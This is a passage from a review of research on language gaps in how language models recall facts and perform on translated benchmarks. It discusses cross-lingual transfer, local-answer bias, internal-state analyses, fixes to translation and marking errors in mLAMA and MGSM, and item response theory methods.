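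Transfer also differs from the matching bonus because it doesn't count questions that a model gets right only in the target language. Gemini 2.0 Pro got 64% of questions right in the source language and 42% right in both languages, so it got 22% right only in the source language. If it got another 22% right only in the target language, it would be equally accurate in both and the source language would have no advantage. That is unlikely, given how the researchers chose the questions, but the two scores don't rule it out.

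Transfer was higher between languages that share a script. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but transfer between it and them was about as high as transfer among the European languages. Figures for single pairs are less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer from German to Indonesian was 100%, but the test has only 16 German questions. Its lowest score, 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, would correspond to 4 correct answers out of 17.

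Goldman and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. Transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger added only about seven points. Overall success kept improving, mainly because the larger models recalled more facts in the source language.

The interpretation assumes that a subject missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the training text in that language. Goldman and colleagues argue for this assumption but didn't check it against a training corpus. A French film site could discuss a German dubbing actor who has no article in the French Wikipedia, and the French article on a film might mention him in passing. Where the assumption fails, the model can answer without transferring knowledge between languages, so the score overstates its ability to do so. An article may also be missing because the edition is small, so absence from the Hindi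 Wikipedia is weaker evidence of lack of interest than absence from the German one.

To test whether the results were due to obscure subjects, the researchers made a second set from the most viewed articles that at least one of the 12 editions lacked. It has 964 questions, each asked only in the languages whose editions lacked the article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer was 67.8%, close to its 65.0% on the main set, so obscurity was not the main cause of the failures.

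### Guessing the home country

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found a large benefit from asking about a country in its own language. They paired 13 languages with one country each, such as Nepali with Nepal and Swahili with Kenya, and wrote about 800 questions that ask which country a city, artist, landmark, festival, athlete or politician belongs to. Fourteen open models answered every question in all 13 languages, and Qwen-2.5-72B graded the answers. Every model made significantly fewer errors when the language matched the country.

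The result could partly reflect guessing, because the correct answer to a matched question is always the country of the question language. Suppose a model doesn't know a share *u* of the facts, in any language, and names the home country of the question language in a share *g* of those cases. Its guess is always wrong on unmatched questions, so its error rate there is *u*. On matched questions it is *u*(1 − *g*). Two measured error rates then give

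*g* = 1 − (matched error / unmatched error)

| Model | Matched error | Unmatched error | *g* that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.7% | 66.0% | 47% |

If Llama-3-8B named the home country for 82% of the facts it didn't know, guessing alone would produce its 21-point gap. That rate is an upper limit, since some of the gap is presumably real knowledge that the model recalls only in the local language. Counting how often its wrong answers to unmatched questions name the home country would help separate guessing from real knowledge.

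Aggarwal and colleagues turn the gap into a "knowledge transferability score":

KTS = 2 × (1 / (1 + |matched error − unmatched error|) − 1/2)

Llama-3-8B scores 0.65 out of 1. If guessing caused the whole gap, the model would have stored the same facts in every language, and its score should be 1.

These experiments also show that a model can get a question wrong before it tries to recall the answer. Llama-3-70B answers France when asked in English where Dijon is, but when asked in Hindi, it mistakes the Hindi spelling of Dijon for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answers Brazil. Scores in Swahili and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, were higher than their small amounts of training text would suggest, possibly because names keep roughly the same spelling as in English.

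*FIBER* (Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how strongly models favour local answers. It tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 16 topics in English, Italian and Turkish. For 13 of the topics, it lists answers associated with Italy and with Turkey. For the locations of sites, the Turkish list is Ankara, Istanbul and Turkey, and the Italian list has eight entries, including Rome and Venice. The models ranked all the candidate answers by probability. The bias score is the share of the local answers that rank in the top ten, averaged over subjects.

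Four topics scored between 0.86 and 0.93: capital cities, the official languages of countries, the languages polyglot celebrities speak and the original languages of books. The other nine scored between 0.02 and 0.52. Turkish questions had a higher bias than Italian ones in 83% of the topics, though the averages were close (0.333 and 0.312).

A high score can have causes other than the question's language. Italian is one of the languages in which famous books appear most often, so a model might rank it in the top ten for any book, even when the question is in Turkish or English. Three of the four high-scoring topics have languages as answers, and there are few languages to choose from, so one can easily reach the top ten. Munis and colleagues don't report how the local answers score when the question is in another language, which a crossed grid would supply. Subtracting that baseline would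 show how much an Italian question raises Italian answers.

### Why the studies disagree about matching

WILA-PopQA shows no reliable benefit from matching the question's language to the subject, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues found a large benefit and ECLeKTic suggests one of similar importance. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of subjects. Facts about a person with articles in nine or more languages are likely to be in English training text, so a model may answer best in its strongest language. If only the Hindi Wikipedia covers a subject, a model is more likely to recall facts about it when asked in Hindi. The KoLasSimpleQA results fit this explanation, since translation into English usually helped on the general questions and hurt on the language-specific ones.

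The two studies also make different comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the average score in matched cells with the average in unmatched cells. Each question appears once in its matched language and 12 times in others, so differences in difficulty between subjects and between languages largely cancel out, and even a modest bonus for matching is visible. Iferroudjene and colleagues checked whether the matched cell had the highest score in its row. A modest bonus isn't enough for that when the question is in a language where models score poorly, such as Arabic.

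Guessing the answer from the question's language also helps less in WILA-PopQA. Arabic is spoken in more than 20 countries, and English, French and German in several each, so the language of a question about citizenship doesn't identify a country. Most of the languages in the other study are tied to a single country. To measure the benefit of matching without the benefit of guessing, a test would need facts that the question's language gives no clue to, such as the year a Nepalese bridge opened.

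### Is the fact missing, or does the model fail to reach it?

Hints can help show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it when asked in another language. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with ECLeKTic. Telling it to use its knowledge of other languages raised overall success only from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. With the source-language article in the prompt, the model reached 94.3%, so it could read across languages almost perfectly. The gains from the smaller hints show that some of the facts it had missed were in its memory, though the title may also have helped by clarifying which person or place a translated name referred to.

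Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, found something similar with facts that have more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. He adapted questions from KLAR into six languages and drew repeated answers from four newer open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick. He used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes, to measure how much the mix of answers differed between two languages. The distance averaged 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Some distance is unavoidable, because two small samples of answers would differ even in the same language. But the distance was 0.41 for occupations and 0.13 for capitals, so it also depends on how much room a question leaves for different answers.

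Manev then told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the point of view of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian person. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved closer to the answers it gave in that person's language. He concludes that the inconsistency comes partly from which answer the model selects. This is convincing for questions with several valid answers, so a test that accepts only one of them will count a legitimate difference in emphasis as a language gap.

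### Looking inside the models

Other researchers look for the missing fact in the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the model's internal state. Normally only the state after the last layer is converted into a prediction of the next token. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the state after earlier layers, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

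Wang and colleagues used it on KLAR with LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. When LLaMA2 answered correctly, the right answer rose in the ranking from about layer 12, both in the question's language and in English. From layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer often rose too, but a wrong one overtook it in the last few layers. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but ended with the Chinese word for Toronto.

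To test this account, they replaced the last layers with a simple linear function,

final state ≈ W × (state at layer *n*) + *b*

where *n* is 30 for LLaMA2 and 21 for BLOOM. They estimated the matrix W and the vector *b* separately for each language, from 25 facts per relation that the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. Further training on 25 facts per relation helped LLaMA2 by less than a point and made BLOOM much worse.

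Wang and colleagues consider the switch to the question's language the main point of failure, but the size of the gain doesn't establish that. Net of any new errors, the shortcut removed about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, though a better shortcut might remove more. They scored it on all of KLAR, including the facts used to fit it, which make up 500 of the 2,619 facts in each language. The models already had those facts right, so including them can't have produced the gain, but the shortcut may have caused fewer new errors on them than it would on other facts.

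*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the two kinds of failure separately. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21.3% of the questions correctly on ten relations in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the right English answer at about layer 21, so the model had retrieved the fact but not put it into the question's language. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer was never the top prediction. Out of every 100 questions, the model answered about 21 correctly, failed at the final language step on 17 and failed earlier on 62.

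They tried to repair each failure by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's state:

- The translation vector is the average state while the model translates a word minus its average state while it recalls a fact. When the researchers added it at layer 21, the model put a correct English answer into the question's language 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%.
- The recall vector is the average state when the prompt contains five worked examples. They added it at layer 3, and the model then found the right English answer more often.

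Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the language that gained most. The model must therefore have stored many of the facts it seemed to lack. The recall vector is the more informative of the two, since without it one might have taken the 78.3% for facts the model had never learned.

However, part of the gain may have nothing to do with language. The researchers expected the answer as the next token, but a model given no examples may begin with another word or not recognise that it should answer. Five worked examples in the prompt, which show the model both the task and the required form, worked better than the vectors. Other studies of KLAR-like questions usually give the model a clearer prompt, so the starting accuracy of 21.3% probably understates what Llama-3.2-3B knows in these languages.

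### Where the facts come from

Checking whether a model could have learned a fact in a given language requires its training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published the training corpus and copies of the model saved during training. They asked each saved copy 1,197 questions from KLAR in 12 languages. For each fact and language, they also counted the documents in the corpus that mention both the subject and the object, such as "法国" (France) and "巴黎" (Paris) for Chinese.

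English accuracy reached about 80% after an eighth of the training steps and hardly rose afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off far earlier, at much lower scores, while languages in Latin script, such as Catalan and Spanish, kept improving. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93 across groups of facts with similar frequency. Frequency may predict single facts much less well.

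For single facts, the researchers looked for the frequency threshold in each language that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It classified 84% of the facts correctly in Greek and 60% in Spanish. The Greek figure is less impressive than it looks because the model fails on most facts in Greek, so a rule that always predicts failure would usually be right. In Catalan, the model correctly answered 384 questions about facts below that language's threshold, compared with seven in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common, and find that transfer works mainly for relations whose answers are names. Some of the apparent transfer may be due to shared spelling, since "Paris" is the same word in English and Catalan.

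Researchers could also use such counts to test ECLeKTic's assumption. For a model with a public corpus, they could count how often each supposedly local fact appears in the other 11 languages and remove the questions that don't need transfer.

All of these internal studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and their proportions may not hold for larger ones. The role of English probably depends on the training data. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and dominated its middle layers, whereas BLOOM's data was 31.3% English and its middle layers produced a mixture of mostly Latin-script languages. Larger models probably also fail in both ways, since Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered some facts when given a hint. But the 78% that Lu and colleagues found for failures before the last step comes from one small model, asked in one way. Only developers can examine the internal states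 of closed models, so outside researchers have to rely on hints and prompt changes.

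## Experiments that change the wording or the marking and keep the question

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on wording or marking by asking the same model the same questions in two wordings, or by marking the same answers under two rules. The model and the facts stay the same, so the capability and items terms of the language gap are fixed, and the difference between the two scores shows the size of the wording or marking term. This works only if the new wording gives the model no extra information and the difference is larger than the variation between two runs of the same test.

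A repair to the test can raise the English score too, so its effect on the gap is

new gap = old gap + rise in English − rise in the other language

The gap that remains may still contain faults that nobody has found.

### Whole sentences in place of filled templates

Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, ran such an experiment on mLAMA, the recall test in 53 languages. Their example is Sofya Kovalevskaya, the first woman to earn a doctorate in mathematics. mLAMA's Russian template for "[X] was born in [Y]" has the masculine verb "родился", where a woman needs "родилась". It also leaves the city's name as "Стокгольм" (Stockholm) instead of "Стокгольме". (Kovalevskaya was born in Moscow and died in Stockholm, but the verb for "died" has the same problem.)

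They put each fact into words in three ways:

- They filled mLAMA's template with the Wikidata labels, as the test's makers intended.
- They filled the English template and had Google Translate translate the whole sentence.
- They had GPT-4o-mini translate the whole English sentence, using the Wikidata names but changing their endings where necessary. The prompt included 20 worked examples for each relation.

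Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, then received the part of the sentence before the object and ranked the correct answer against up to 50 wrong ones of the same type. The score is the share of facts for which the model ranked a correct answer first. The test covered 15 relations in the four Slavic languages and eight in the other five.

| Correct answer ranked first | Template | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
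|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | not tested |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | not tested |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | not tested |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | not tested |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | not tested |

Google Translate's sentences raised the score in seven of the nine languages, by as much as 24 points in Indonesian. The Chinese scores are weak evidence about wording, because a random choice among 51 candidates is right 2% of the time.

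The reasons for the gains differ by language. In Danish, Google Translate chose better endings, articles and prepositions. In Vietnamese and Indonesian, where words change form much less, the gain came mostly from better translations of the relation itself. The worst mistranslation of a relation is in Czech, where mLAMA's template for "The capital of [X] is [Y]" uses "kapitál", which means financial capital. With the right term, "hlavní město", the score on that relation rose from 52% to 89%. The relation supplies 453 of the roughly 3,900 Czech facts, so if every fact counts equally, this word accounts for about 4 of the 9 points that Czech gained.

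The same word would also have misled anyone studying how models store facts. Even with the faulty template, Llama 2 scored 79% on the reverse relation, "[X] is the capital of [Y]", which was 27 points higher than on the original relation. Models often know a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other, and this gap looks like a clear case of that. With Google Translate's sentences, the scores were 89% and 83%, a gap of 6 points.

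Semenov and Sennrich compare scores only within a language. mLAMA has up to ten times as many facts in some languages as in others, and their own sample has about 6,600 facts in Russian but fewer than 2,000 in Croatian. These differences can make comparisons across languages misleading. In the table, Llama 2 scores 20 points higher in Croatian than in Russian with the templates, although its training data contained 0.13% Russian and only about 0.01% Croatian. The most likely explanation is that the Croatian facts are easier, since subjects that have Croatian labels tend to be famous.

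### How much of the gain is grammar

Google Translate sometimes added information as well as correcting the grammar. For example, "The Pianist" could be a film title or an ordinary phrase, and the translation might make clear that it is a film. Semenov and Sennrich found that even adding brackets could move the correct answer up the ranking. These gains come from an easier question, so they overstate how much bad grammar hurts.

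GPT-4o-mini's sentences are a better control, because its instructions required it to use the Wikidata names and phrase each relation uniformly. Scores with these sentences were higher than with the templates by 3.3 points in Russian, 3.6 in Czech and 0.4 in Ukrainian, but 5.4 points lower in Croatian. By this measure, less than half of the gain in Russian and Czech comes from fluent wording alone. The lower score in Croatian suggests either that a fluent sentence can be a worse prompt or that GPT-4o-mini wrote poorer Croatian.

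A check on women's places of birth and death comes closer to isolating the effect of the verb's gender. The templates always used the wrong gender, while GPT-4o-mini used the right one in 93% to 98% of the sentences. Scores with GPT-4o-mini's sentences rose from 37% to 45% in Russian, from 38% to 47% in Czech and from 31% to 36% in Ukrainian, but fell from 55% to 49% in Croatian. The published percentages fit samples of only 150, 88, 61 and 33 women respectively, so the Croatian drop is a difference of two women. Correcting the gender probably helps a little, but these samples are too small to say how much.

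mLAMA accepts only the dictionary form of an answer, such as "Стокгольм". In the same experiment, Semenov and Sennrich also accepted the inflected form, which Llama 2 ranked about six to eight places higher on average, even after the faulty templates. Marking that accepts only the dictionary form therefore rejects the form that the model tends to rank higher.

These results all come from one small model. The mLAMA paper had found that correcting the German, Hindi and Japanese templates by hand made little difference to mBERT, so sensitivity to wording may vary between models. Stronger models may tolerate bad grammar better, but no model could reliably guess that a question about money is meant to be about cities.

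### Translation and number formats in MGSM

The best-known correction of a translated test concerns MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on it with a widely used marking program. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points, but its Swahili score was only 2.4 points below its English score. Models are trained on far more French text than Swahili text, so the researchers examined the test itself.

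Some translations changed the meaning of the problem. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. In the German version, the lower price applies to every glass after the first. For 16 glasses, the English wording gives 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64 and the German gives 5 + 15 × 3 = $50. A model that reads the German correctly answers $50 and is marked wrong. Another problem asks in English how many girls are not in the scouts, but the German version asks how many are.

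The marking program marked some correct answers wrong. It treated a dot as a decimal point, but French writers may use one to separate thousands. When a model answered "2.000", meaning two thousand, the program removed the zeros after the dot and compared "2" with the correct answer, 2000. It also rejected answers in Bengali digits, such as "৪২" for 42, which models sometimes gave to Bengali problems.

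Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and wrote a new program, which takes the last number in the reply, removes dots, commas and spaces, and converts Bengali digits. It works only because every MGSM answer is a whole number, since it would read "2.5" as 25. They also report the effect of each change separately:

| Score | Original test | New marking only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
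| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8% | 81.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% |

GPT-5's gap between English and French fell to 1.2 points (17.6 + 2.0 − 18.4), or three questions. More than half of the French gain came from marking alone. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B gained nothing from better questions until the program could read its answers, so the combined effect of wording and marking isn't always the sum of their separate effects.

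### Whether the gap really closed

Peter and colleagues looked for faulty questions in a way that makes the gap between languages more likely to shrink. Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, used Gemini to check that all the facts were still there, and retested the models. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English original. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions, most of them because they were ambiguous.

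If a Telugu translation were correct but contained a word that strong models tend to misread, this procedure would replace the translation until the models understood it, and the test would no longer detect that weakness. The procedure also catches only mistakes that lower scores. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", but most models guessed the intended meaning, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they read the question themselves. A mistranslation that made a problem easier would be just as hard to notice. A more neutral design would have translators check every question without knowing which ones the models had failed.

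The objection doesn't apply to the marking. The new program marked the same replies more accurately, and this alone raised GPT-5's French score by ten points. The smaller models' scores are also a partial check on the new questions, since the strong models' failures triggered the new translations. Gemma 3 12B's gap between English and French fell from 15.2 points to 4.0, but its gap between English and Swahili only fell from 13.2 to 12.0. One would expect this if the French gap came mostly from the test and the Swahili gap mostly from the model. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

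The corrected test is too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored between 98.0% and 100% in all 11 languages. At 99% accuracy, the standard error on 250 questions is 0.6 points, so chance alone could spread 11 scores over about two points. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that a harder test might still reveal gaps. Comparing individual questions might also reveal them, since a question can be unusually difficult in one language even when the averages agree.

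### What a translation error costs

Most makers of translated tests don't repair them question by question, so it is useful to know how much the remaining errors matter. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated this for English tests that the translation program DeepL had put into 20 European languages. They had four language models mark the errors in the translations and compared eight other models' answers on items with and without an error. Their main equation is

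P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

Here T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model solved the item in English. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability. The coefficient β₁ shows whether a translation error is associated with a lower chance of success, with the other terms held fixed.

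Items with a translation error were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly, depending on which model marked the errors. Among items that the tested model solved in English, the loss was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2, the annotator that agreed best with professional translators, found errors in 63% of the translated items, with a loss of 6.8 points each, so the average loss across all items is about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. Each additional 10% of items with an error lowers the score by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

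Thellmann and colleagues found that removing the estimated effect of translation errors would hardly change the ranking of the models, because all of them lose about the same amount. The errors matter more when comparing languages. The English test has no translation errors, so the whole loss adds to the gap between English and any other language. Translated languages can also lose different amounts. If 80% of the Lithuanian items and 40% of the French ones had an error, a loss of 6.8 points per faulty item would put Lithuanian 2.7 points behind French in a model that was equally good at both.

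This study is weaker evidence than the experiments on mLAMA and MGSM because it didn't change the questions. A sentence that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand in the other language, even when translated well, and the control for the English answer wouldn't remove that effect. The error marks are also unreliable, as GPT-5.2 scored only 0.55 out of 1 for agreement with the professional translators on which words were wrong. Random mistakes in the marks would shrink the measured difference between faulty and correct items, so the true effect of a translation error may be larger.

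### Questions whose right answer depends on the place

Even a perfect translation of a question can have a different correct answer. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) gives the example of how long the Twin Towers took to build. An English speaker probably means the World Trade Center, which took 11 years. In Korean, the question may refer to the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, which took four. A test that translates the English question and keeps the English answer marks the Korean answer wrong.

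The search for questions that depend on place began with 3,000 questions from existing English tests, which GPT-4.1 translated into seven languages. GPT-4.1 then searched the web and wrote an answer for each language. If any answer differed in meaning from the English one, three human annotators checked it against the evidence. This process flagged 2,356 of the questions as dependent on place.

The real number must be much lower. Roh and colleagues' examples include the questions of who won *America's Got Talent* in 2015 and who coaches the Toronto Raptors. The answer to the second changes over time, but neither answer depends on where the speaker lives. In such cases, GPT-4.1 may simply have found a wrong or outdated answer in one of the languages.

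The scores don't support their figure either. Averaged over the eight languages, Gemma 3 12B matched the reference answer exactly on 42.7% of the unflagged questions and 20.1% of the flagged ones. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of local knowledge. But in English, where the answers are the original ones, the score also fell, from 59.1% to 37.7%. The flagged questions are apparently just harder, or have less reliable answers.

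*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller and cleaner test. Annotators translated 44 questions into 12 languages and wrote the answers for 49 places, and a second annotator checked them. The questions don't name a place, but their answers depend on it, such as what the emergency number is or when the tax year ends. Across 32 models, replies in languages other than English included the US answer in 50% of cases. That answer happens to be correct for only 26% of the places, as with the legal drinking age, which is 21 in both the US and Indonesia.

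Many of these replies were still useful. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, and in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one. Test designers have to choose how to mark the first kind. A program that looks for the local answer anywhere in the reply would accept it, but one that requires an exact match would not. Questions in a language such as Spanish, which the test covers for 20 places, often have no single right answer.

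Translating local questions into English creates the opposite problem. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and labeled some "region-conditional", meaning that the right answer can differ by region. Typical examples are questions about speed limits and voting ages. They asked each question in its original language and in an English translation by GPT-5.5.

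| Accuracy | Region-conditional, original | Region-conditional, English | Same answer everywhere, original | Same answer everywhere, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | 69.7% | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% | 67.7% | 77.0% | 76.0% |

All three models lost more from translation on region-conditional questions than on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those on mathematics. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points on the first kind and 1.0 on the second. This is probably because an exam question from Peru may not mention Peru, and its English version then gives the model no clue to the country. However, GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and people agreed with them only 76% of the time. Most of the open models did better in English on both kinds of question, presumably because they read the original languages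 less well.

### Translating more carefully

*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) describes an automated way to produce better translations. In older ones, software often translated the question and the answer options separately, so they don't fit together grammatically. The paper's program translates them in one prompt and produces several candidates, five in the paper's tests. A model then ranks the candidates in several rounds, with each candidate appearing once in every position, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Finally, the model corrects the winner. With N candidates, this takes 2N + 1 calls to the model.

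One study translated four English tests into eight languages of eastern and southern Europe, and ran models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on the new and existing versions. Scores were higher on the new versions, by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 on Winogrande, a test in which the model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. A Gemini model compared the new Ukrainian MMLU with the one in Global-MMLU, the test in Anthropic's table, and preferred the new translation for 62% of the questions and the old one for 14%.

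A bad translation can also raise scores, though Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as further evidence of better translations. For example, an English reader has to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big." In French, the masculine ending of "trop grand" reveals the answer, because the trophy ("le trophée") is masculine and the suitcase ("la valise") is feminine. The program aims to remove such hints, which should lower scores except where the old endings pointed to the wrong option. Comparing the output with human translation would be a better check. The paper includes one such comparison, for Winogrande in Bulgarian, and models scored higher on the professional translation than on the automated one.

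### Judging English against English

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) has a model translate 100 English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, translate the results back into English. Three smaller models compare each original sentence with its back-translation and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. These judges see only English, so it doesn't matter how well they know Khmer or Tigrinya.

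Three linguists rated 300 of the same pairs. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the judges' averages, and the figure was similar for languages with many resources (0.80) and few (0.78). The size of the judges' error also matters for all but the easiest comparisons. The judges scored 0.29 points below the linguists for the best-resourced languages, 0.35 below for the middle group and the same as them for the least-resourced. On M-GATE's published scale from 0 to 1, this would make the gap between the best- and least-resourced languages look about 0.07 smaller than it is.

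That is small compared with the gaps between languages. On the harder half of the sentences, the models' average score was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Burkert and colleagues consider the scores comparable across all 29 languages because the source sentences are the same. They add that a low score may reflect the distance between English and the other language as well as the model's ability.

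Round-trip translation can also hide mistakes. A model that mistranslates a word may reverse its own mistake on the way back, and one that leaves a difficult word in English loses no points. The score therefore measures how well meaning survives both steps, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the Fijian translation is good.

In M-GATE's other task, models judge whether a sentence contains an error. In Finnish, for example, "Thaimaaseen" ("to Thailand") is wrong and should be "Thaimaahan". Linguists wrote the sentences for each language separately and kept the ones that the most models misjudged. Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between languages, since nothing ensures that 100 difficult Finnish sentences are as difficult as 100 Khmer ones.

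### Applying the results to Wikidata items

Only the mLAMA experiment used items generated from Wikidata. Its results apply directly to mLAMA and probably to BMLAMA, which took some of its questions from mLAMA. Any lessons from the other studies for such test sets are inferences, some stronger than others.

The inference about marking is strong, because a program that compares text will reject a correct number written in different digits, whatever its source. Wikidata contains dates, heights and populations, so a model that gives Marie Curie's year of birth in Bengali digits ("১৮৬৭") would be marked wrong if the answer key has "1867".

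The average score loss from a translation error is harder to apply to tests built from templates. In a translated exam, each error affects one question, but a wrong template affects every item of its relation, as "kapitál" did. Template errors are also easier to find, because a test with 41 relations has only 41 templates per language for a native speaker to read, plus some filled examples to check gender and case. The speaker should read all the templates, not only those on which models do badly, or the test will acquire the same bias as the corrected MGSM.

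Questions that leave out the place should be rare in Wikidata tests, because a triple such as (France, emergency phone number, 112) includes the country. Ambiguous names are still a problem, as with the wrestler whose Wikidata label is "Kane" in English and "Glenn Jacobs" in French.

Wikidata's identifiers could serve the purpose that English serves in M-GATE, as they already do in MAKIEval, but this would still miss correct answers in languages with few labels and aliases.

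## Statistical tests of whether items and scores mean the same in every language

Correcting mLAMA and MGSM required a person or program to find faults in the translations, but statistical tests use only the answers. A researcher compares many models' answers to the same items in two languages and looks for items whose difficulty relative to the rest changes between the languages. Psychologists and school examiners developed these methods for people, who also take tests in different languages.

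### What it takes to compare two versions of a test

Scores on two versions of a test can be compared only if both versions measure the same thing on the same scale, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the statistical methods, defines a single item as invariant if equally able test-takers have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. The French version of a German mathematics question may have a lower pass rate because the French pupils know less mathematics. The question violates invariance only if French and German pupils with equal knowledge do unequally well on it.

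International school surveys put a lot of work into making their tests comparable across languages. For the 2025 round of PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, the OECD reports that one company controlled the linguistic quality of the tests and another served as translation referee. Statistical analysis follows once the pupils have answered. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes analysing each item and using item response theory, a family of models that estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Examiners can then remove an item whose difficulty changed in translation.

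Researchers can give every language version of a test to the same language models, whereas in PISA different pupils answer in each country. But a model may be much better at answering in English than in Swahili, so researchers have to treat Gemma in Swahili and Gemma in English as two different test-takers.

### The Rasch model

The simplest model in item response theory is the Rasch model. It gives every test-taker an ability θ and every item a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

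P(correct) = logistic(θ − *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in units called logits. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Each one-logit increase in ability, or decrease in difficulty, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

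An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder or easier in one language than that language's overall level predicts. If Finnish items are typically 0.5 logits harder than their English originals and one of them is 2 logits harder, that item has a DIF of 1.5 logits. The German MGSM problem in which the discount applied to the wrong glasses should show DIF, because strong models that read the German correctly would still be marked wrong.

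Wallin and Huang point out that DIF doesn't prove an item faulty. If a question depends on a word that every English schoolchild knows but few Finnish schoolchildren do, it will be harder in Finnish even when the translation is perfect. Test makers can use DIF to identify which items to reread.

### How many items shift in translation

The largest study of this kind on language models is Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They ran 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on 400 Global-MMLU questions in each of seven languages. This gave 568,900 answers, each marked right or wrong. They estimated the difficulty of every item separately in each language.

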